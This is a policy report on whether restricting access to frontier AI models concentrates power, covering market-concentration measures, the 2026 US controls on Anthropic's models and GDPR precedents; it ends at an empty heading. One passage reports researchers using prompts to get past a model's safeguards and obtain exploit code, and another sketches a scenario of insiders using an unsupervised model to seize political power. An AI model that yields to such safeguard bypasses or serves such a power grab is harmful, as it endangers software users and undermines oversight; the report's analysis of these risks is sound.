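# Does restricting access to frontier AI concentrate power? The evidence from past dual-use restrictions

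## What is being restricted, and what would concentrated power look like?

Access restrictions on frontier AI are rules and company decisions that limit who may use the most capable AI models or obtain the files needed to run them. Governments and developers justify them mainly by the fear that attackers will use such models to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Critics answer that restrictions leave the strongest models with a few companies and the officials who supervise them. *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, June 2026) describes two camps. One wants tight control over who can use and build frontier models. The other sees the safety warnings, "sincere or not", as a way to restrict competition, and considers the resulting concentration of power the greater danger. Asawa and Gonzalez think both worries are legitimate.

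Similar disputes have arisen before. In the 1990s the United States controlled the export of encryption software, and in 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. Both episodes are over, so we can examine how the restrictions affected the balance of power as well as what people feared they would do.

### Models, weights and copies

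A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A single general-purpose model can write prose and software, answer questions in chemistry and operate a computer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes how developers make one. They build a network of simple processing units and feed it enormous quantities of text and other data. Whenever the model errs, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between units. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and much of the argument about access comes from that difference.

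The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a partner's. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most of their developers withhold the training data and code. Without these, users can modify the model but cannot rebuild it. Licence terms may forbid certain uses, though developers can do little to enforce them. Meta's licence barred military use, for example, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

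Developers can also copy part of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training another model, usually a weaker one, on the first model's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its own models, and the fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the earlier training of the model being fine-tuned. A competitor with enough access to a closed service can try the same with someone else's model.

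Frontier models are dual-use, meaning the same ability serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, a tool that finds security flaws helps a program's maintainer repair them and helps an intruder break in. Taking the tool away from everyone would prevent some break-ins, but it would also leave many maintainers without it.

### From internal use to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to AI systems, from fully closed to fully open, and a tension along that range between concentrating power and mitigating risks. Four positions on the range are enough for the present dispute.

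At the closed end, a company keeps a model for its own staff. Outsiders can neither misuse nor test it, and may not know that it exists. Under vetted access, only approved organisations or people may use the model. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a small group of organisations access to a model called Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. A filtered public service is open to nearly everyone, through an app or an interface that lets other programs send requests, but the company's filters block some requests. Some companies also let customers adapt the model through that service. At the open end, the developer publishes the weights, sometimes with the training data and code.

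Publishing a model differs from every more limited form of access because the developer loses control afterwards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model, which includes monitoring use, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, cutting off a customer, improving the safeguards, and withdrawing the model. None of this works on a copy that someone has already downloaded. A developer can therefore restrict a model first and publish it later, but cannot do the reverse. This is a good argument for caution as long as the effects of a restriction also wear off when it ends, which is less certain because a rival that went out of business in the meantime does not come back.

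Several proposals tie the degree of access to the degree of danger. *Asymmetry by Design*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes promoting access to models with cyber capabilities when the risk is low, managing it when the risk is moderate, and denying it by default when the risk is high. Even the strictest approach leaves selected defenders with access, so someone has to select them. It is hard to think of a workable restriction that would avoid this choice.

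Access also depends on more than permission. *Beyond Release* (2025) adds the resources a model requires, how easy it is to use, and how useful it is once running. A free download changes little for a hospital that has neither the computers to run the model nor the staff to maintain it.

### Four directions in which power could shift

Concentration of power means that market share, control over others' access, or coercive ability shifts to fewer hands. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes groups with "access to or ownership of" powerful systems in its definition. Distinguishing access from ownership helps because a government that owns no model may still decide who uses one.

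**Towards a few AI firms.** The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated (Akimitsu, 2026). Akimitsu's study, in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain. Two other works from 2026, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, also calculate it for AI models, and the results differ widely.

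| What the index counts | Period | HHI | Equal-sized equivalent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' market shares | early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| Use of models on one platform, by provider | July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 providers | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models produced, by developer | 2025 | about 490 | 20 developers | Akimitsu |
| Business relationships around AI models | 2026 study | about 360 | 28 organisations | *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* |
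| Frontier models produced, by country | January–July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 countries | Akimitsu |

The lowest score comes from counting relationships between organisations, whatever their size, and the study warns that using revenue shares would probably give a higher score. The platform figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different providers. Its customers are presumably more willing than most to switch providers, so this figure may also understate concentration. The score of 2,086 is the closest to an ordinary market measure. It is down from 4,558 in early 2023, as OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent within 18 months. The market is still highly concentrated by the threshold the agencies have used since 2023, although *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* classes it as "moderately concentrated", which fits their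 old threshold of 2,500.

Counting new entrants separately is useful because an index can fall just because the second-largest firm catches up with the largest. Neither measure captures power gained outside markets. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of their company's next model, with no effective oversight, and use it to try to seize political power. This could happen without any change in the company's market share.

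**Towards the officials who grant access.** A government that decides who may use a model gains power partly at the expense of the firm that built it. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported such a shift in the United States in July 2026. No index measures this shift, but one can check how much of the decision goes unreviewed: whether the criteria are public, whether officials must give reasons, whether a refused applicant can appeal, and whether the power lapses unless a legislature renews it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts bypassing normal governance, by emergency declaration or executive order, as one mark of an "extraordinary" intervention. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests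 that companies are confused about how the American list of approved companies works. A list like that would do badly on most of these tests.

**Towards some countries.** The relevant measure here is dependence on foreign suppliers. Akimitsu's index, calculated by country, rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models counted and American organisations released 68. That gives an index of a little over 4,000, still more than twice the threshold for high concentration.

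The harm from dependence varies with the gap between the best AI systems and cheap or open alternatives, which *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a country that loses access loses little, but if it is large, a decision like that of the US in June 2026, which briefly cut off all foreign users of Anthropic's strongest models, could do real damage. Reducing one kind of concentration may also increase another. Akimitsu reports that about two thirds of OpenRouter traffic in July 2026 went to Chinese open-weight models. These models give customers an alternative to the American firms, but they also give many of those customers a Chinese supplier.

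**Towards customers who have access.** Two banks or two software companies may compete on equal terms until one gets a better model six months before the other. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, support vetted access because it gives defenders time, but concede that it draws a sharp line between "AI haves and have-nots". They worry most about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which run critical systems on small security budgets. According to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, the launch partners in Anthropic's programme included 12 major technology firms, while federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure appeared less involved. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, were among the 12, so an advantage for customers can also be one for AI firms. The useful measures are who is on the approved list,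 how long their head start lasts, and whether they then take business from those left off it.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a market's index rises from 1,500 to 2,000 while a restriction is in force. If the rising cost of computing would have taken the index to 1,900 anyway, the restriction accounts for only 100 of the 500 points. Meroni (2025), in *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation in Action*, a presentation from the European Commission's research service, defines a policy's effect as the difference between the observed outcome and the outcome that would have occurred without it. Nobody can observe that second outcome, the counterfactual, directly, so it has to be estimated from a comparison.

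Many other factors push AI towards concentration. Few organisations can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, and even fewer supply the hardware. Akimitsu reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of the specialised chips and that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a theoretical feedback loop in which users generate data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. If the loop is strong enough, it pushes the market towards monopoly even if no firm behaves badly and no government restricts anything. The fall in the index since 2023 is some evidence against that prediction, though the loop may only have begun to matter recently.

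The same caution applies when concentration falls. A market that opened up while restrictions tightened might have opened up further without them.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* examines the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, using records of the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after enforcement began, sites cut their use of vendors by 15 percent for EU residents. They were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent. Technology and costs do not change much in a week, so the law is the most likely cause. The study is among the clearest evidence of its kind, and it shows that a rule written for another purpose can favour the biggest suppliers. Restrictions on AI may not have the same effect, or an effect of the same size.

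The encryption controls and the research pause lasted for years, and much else changed in that time, so it is hard to isolate their effects. The best evidence of what would have happened without them comes from firms and laboratories that did similar work but were not restricted, because they were abroad or had an exemption.

### Four questions for each past case

Past restrictions differed in what they withheld, from whom and for how long. Some rules keep a product from foreign buyers and others stop research at home, but neither kind necessarily keeps the knowledge from a determined attacker. Duration matters to the case for restriction because defenders need enough time to prepare, and to the case against it because a competitor can more easily survive six months of exclusion than ten years.

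*Who was exempted?* An exemption frees a named party, product or use from a restriction that applies to others. It can protect harmless work, but it can also give an advantage to those with the lawyers to apply for one. Exemptions show where officials used their discretion.

An assessment of who gained or lost ground should look separately at firms, officials, countries and customers, and compare how each fared with what would probably have happened without the restriction. Incumbents, meaning the firms, laboratories or states already in a strong position when the restriction began, need particular attention. If they were ahead both before and after, that alone doesn't show that the restriction affected their position.

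*How did the restriction hinder defenders and researchers?* Kapoor and Narayanan object that restrictions on dual-use tools burden the tools' makers and legitimate users instead of the people who do the harm. Ee and Kraprayoon, who are more favourable to restriction, accept that it delays useful innovations and makes developers' claims harder to check. An assessment should weigh these drawbacks against any misuse the restriction prevented. How much it prevented depends on marginal risk, which is the harm wider access would have added beyond what other tools already made possible.

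## Who decides today who may use the strongest models?

At the start of 2026, American AI companies decided for themselves who could use their models. By July, federal officials were approving who got the strongest ones, sometimes customer by customer. The change came through an executive order, three letters to one company and a request to another, without a new law from Congress.

### Anthropic picks its partners

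Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos on 7 April, under the name Project Glasswing. According to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The company expected other developers to reach the same level soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

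Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, with more from power, water and healthcare than before. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company chose partners where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

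This test makes sense for defence, because fixing widely used software protects everyone who runs it. It also favours organisations that are already large, or that supply large ones. A small hospital benefits only when its suppliers fix their products. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

At this stage Anthropic needed no special legal authority, because it held the weights and could choose its customers. It suggested that an independent body might one day take over this kind of work. Until then, an organisation that Anthropic turned down could not appeal to anyone outside the company.

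### The order of 2 June and the letter of 12 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. It directs officials to set up a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to select those partners.

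All of this is voluntary under the order. One clause rules out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and under another, no one has a right to enforce the order in court. The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have a model to themselves. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that this vagueness could suit the leading AI firms as well as the White House, because well-connected firms can expect to influence how officials use their discretion.

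Officials soon went beyond the voluntary process. On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters that blocked many requests about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either version anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, as News Times reported in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

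Anthropic received the US government's directive at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* by the law firm Spencer Fane (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both affected models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

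Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the right prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration code. If this is accurate, the technique added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated.

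The government's stated worry was broader than one technique. Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said it had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications receive, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

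Amazon's role is awkward because it competes with Anthropic and also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. The published accounts don't show that Amazon meant to harm a competitor. But its private report led to the removal of Anthropic's main product, and customers had no chance to see the evidence or respond to it.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for his legal grounds, the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked who in the administration would decide whether to restore it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

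### Access for named organisations

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter to Anthropic, he exempted "certain trusted partners", listed in an annex, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that there were more than 100 partners, all American, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.

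*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month. The exemption therefore covered perhaps half as many organisations, and it excluded the foreign partners. Semafor reported that officials had worried about partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications company. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

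OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on the same day, but only to a small group. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to limit the launch, and it agreed, though the government invoked no legal power. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the request said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

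Quartz (2026) reported that the preview went to 20 partners. Accounts of who chose them differ a little. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's public announcement, says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it would keep the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It accepted the process because it thought this was the quickest route to a wide release.

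That release came on 9 July, after more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he did not say what they were.

By then Anthropic's models were back too. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but refused more harmless requests. The company promised officials earlier access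 to important models and computing power for joint research.

Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, which had represented a customer suing over the shutdown, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

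### Is using a model remotely an export?

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found nothing new in the use of such a letter, but called the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order covered every foreigner in the world, whereas the earlier letters concerned specific buyers.

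It also stretched the meaning of "export". American export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country, as well as "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. If Anthropic gave its weights to a foreign engineer in California, that would probably count as a deemed export. But a customer in Canada who uses Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, not its weights.

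Until June, Commerce had treated this kind of remote use as a service. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked the power. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for using rules about specific countries to impose a worldwide licence requirement.

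Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the converted version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source code that programmers write. The government might reply that distillation makes access to a model as good as a transfer, but the possibility of distillation seems no stronger a reason for control than the possibility of recovering source code.

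Another theory is that an individual answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That could justify blocking such answers, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export-control statute, as MLex reported in *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once access was restored, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The restriction had lasted 18 days, and one that short will usually end before a court can rule on it. No judge decided whether remote use is an export, so Commerce can make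 the same argument again.

Anthropic did better in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk early in the year. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) traces the label to Anthropic's refusal to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In late August a federal judge struck down the label as a violation of the company's constitutional rights (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Axios, 2026). Officials who invoke national security can therefore lose in court, but this case took about half a year, which is a long time to go without a new model.

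### An unpublished framework

In July, CNBC reported that the government had begun to decide which organisations could join Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme called Daybreak. Constantin says the decisions were to go through a new federal programme, Gold Eagle. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources. The White House described participation as voluntary.

On 4 August the White House showed leading AI companies the framework that Trump had ordered in June. It does not plan to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of its content. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said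 officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models, the subject of a separate dispute in July, seem to fall outside it.

The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also secret. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). A small developer therefore can't find out from public documents whether the framework covers its next model, and a hospital can't find out how to become a trusted partner. The large companies at the August meeting know more. Forlini's sources said some smaller firms also attended, while Nolan's described only a handful of companies.

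### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials now act as a licensing authority because they set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public may have it. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access before an election and deny it to the other, though this example is hypothetical. It also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. On the right, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors.

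Between 12 and 30 June, Anthropic needed a licence to offer Fable 5 to any foreign customer, so the description was literally true of that model. The same was true of Mythos 5, except that the listed partners were exempt from 26 June. GPT-5.6 is less clear. The Center for American Progress suggests OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. But Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the shutdown, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

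Later statements by officials support the critics more strongly. When a congressman asked Kessler in July how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company that refuses a voluntary review after hearing these statements takes a considerable risk.

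The government defends these steps as security measures. After the partial release of 26 June, a Commerce spokesman said the department had spent two weeks working to keep America ahead in AI "while safeguarding our security". A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the administration wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models this powerful. Neither company rejected government involvement altogether. Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as it acts under a statute and through a transparent process.

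Access to the most capable closed models works much like licensing, but without the protections that a licensing law would normally include. There are no published criteria, and an organisation left off a list has no known way to challenge the decision. Bills in Congress would change some of this.

### Autumn 2026

Companies also still restrict access on their own initiative. On 6 October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a larger programme with three levels of access. Security teams, including those at organisations outside the original group, can apply for the level that suits their work.

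Later that month, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in a widely used comparison of AI models while only selected users could try it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Companies may limit a launch for ordinary reasons, such as too little computing power, so the limited release alone is not evidence of government pressure. Still, for a time most people could not use the top-ranked model.

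On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Lutnick's letter had restricted that kind of use. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

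The strongest models may be ones that no customer can use. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely, and that some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

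It would also leave the company's own staff as the only users. The federal framework may do little about this. Nolan reports that officials asked companies to submit models when they are nearly ready for launch, so officials might never receive a model that its developer doesn't intend to launch.

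## How could restricting access entrench those already ahead?

A restriction entrenches the leading firm only if it burdens rivals more than the leader and the difference lasts. Restrictions don't always favor the leader. In June 2026 the export controls took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market while its competitors went on selling theirs. Critics have suggested several ways a restriction could entrench a leading firm.

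### The cost of following the rules

Safety testing, security staff, lawyers and record-keeping can cost a developer roughly the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A small firm has less revenue to pay for them, so it must charge more, do less research or ask its investors for money. Some small firms then close or never start, which leaves more customers for larger ones.

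Suppose every AI developer keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, and then a new rule costs each of them $20 million a year.

| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 million | $10 billion |
| Compliance cost | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 40% | 0.2% |
| Profit before the rule | $5 million | $1 billion |
| Profit after the rule | loss of $15 million | $980 million |

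If neither firm lost customers, the small firm would have to raise its prices by 40 percent to restore its old profit, and the large firm by 0.2 percent. At the same profit margin, any firm with revenue under $200 million would lose money.

Comparing the cost with revenue can mislead, though, because many AI startups rely on investors' money. If the small firm were spending $500 million on a frontier model, the rule would add 4 percent to the cost. Compliance costs of this size are therefore unlikely to determine who builds frontier models. They matter more to firms that build smaller models, or that adapt and host models built by others.

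Lawmakers can also exempt small developers or less capable models. This argument would fail if small firms entered and survived under a rule as often as in a similar market without it, perhaps because specialists sold them cheap compliance services.

### What happened after the EU's privacy law

Concentration among website vendors jumped after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, but the change looks different over a longer period. In *Privacy & market concentration*, the working paper behind *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software that posed as a user in France to visit leading websites throughout 2018. The software recorded which outside vendors each site used for advertising, hosting and other services. They then calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) from each vendor's share of all site-vendor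 links.

| Type of vendor | HHI before the law | Change after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The overall 17 percent rise in concentration had almost disappeared by the end of the year. Of the four largest categories, only advertising was still more concentrated than before.

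Google and Facebook account for the initial rise. Concentration among the other vendors fell by 6 percent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

Customers' caution may entrench large suppliers more than compliance costs do. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, point out that a website can be liable for its vendors' violations. A large vendor then looks safer because it has more resources to deal with legal trouble. A bank choosing an AI supplier under unclear rules might think the same way, which would strengthen an incumbent even if every supplier could afford to comply.

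Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the law and six months after it. They too found that Google gained slightly, with its share of the whole market rising 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent. Its share of analytics rose 1.4 points from 39 percent, but its share of video and audio players fell 1.1 points from 76 percent.

Neither team had a clean comparison group, because websites outside the law's reach changed their behaviour too. Peukert and colleagues checked piracy sites, which already operate in a legal grey area, and found no significant change there, which makes the law a more likely cause of the changes elsewhere. Both teams counted links between sites and vendors, so their results don't show what happened to prices. The effect may have faded because competition recovered, or because websites stopped worrying about enforcement, as regulators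 issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

Research on neighbouring markets is mixed. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no large effect on how tracking software was distributed across Android apps in the UK, where Google and Facebook already dominated. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that newcomers did well in the market for tools that ask website visitors for consent. Before the law, more than 40 percent of the sites using such a tool had chosen Iubenda, but two new competitors, Cookiebot and OneTrust, quickly eroded its lead. The review *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) concludes that small firms' position worsened, but it bases this on the same two website studies.

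A rule can move business to the largest suppliers within days, although much of the shift may not last. The AI restrictions of June 2026 ended before anyone could have measured a lasting effect.

### Exemptions for firms that officials know

Suppose officials restrict a model and then exempt organisations whose security they trust. They can take days to clear a company they have worked with before and months to clear an unknown applicant. In the meantime, the exempt company uses the model to win some customers from competitors that lack it. It also builds a record of safe use, which helps its next application. In the 1990s, US officials similarly gave certain encryption products from the company RSA easier treatment under export controls.

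The list of trusted partners for Mythos 5 included major American companies, but this alone doesn't show favouritism. Officials wanted organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and many of those are large. A fair test would compare applicants officials already knew with applicants they didn't, where both had equally good security and equally important systems. If both groups were approved at the same rate and after the same wait, being known to officials would have made no difference. Nobody outside the government can run this test while the list and the applications are secret.

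Companies that already have access may also influence how officials judge everyone else. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic said it had started developing a framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners for communicating levels of risk to government and industry. These companies' expertise is a good reason to involve them, but they would also benefit if the framework treated their own products as the norm.

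### A head start that grows

Early access might let a company improve its products and research faster than its rivals. Suppose it works at *m* times their speed while it alone has a model. After *t* months it has gained

(m − 1) × t

months on them. If it works 20 percent faster for six months, it gains 1.2 months. Once rivals get the model too, the lead stops growing.

For the advantage to compound, a longer lead must itself make the company faster. Let *L₀* be the lead at the start, in months, and let each month of lead add *a* to the company's relative speed. The lead after *t* months is then

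L(t) = L₀ × eᵃᵗ

In a hypothetical case where the company starts three months ahead and *a* = 0.05, it initially works 15 percent faster, and its lead doubles in about 14 months. Even a modest effect like this could eventually leave rivals far behind if nothing interrupted it.

In June 2026 there was little sign of an effect that strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company had not seen AI double the pace of the company's progress in a sustained way. However, the example above requires a much smaller speedup.

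Later evidence points to faster change. In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. This calculation doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

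A leader that speeds up doesn't always get further ahead, since its rivals may speed up too. OpenAI had a model with reportedly "Mythos-like" abilities less than three months after Anthropic began its limited release of Mythos. If the gap between the leaders doesn't grow while one of them has exclusive use of a strong model, the advantage isn't compounding, though smaller developers could still be falling behind both.

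### From a technical lead to political power

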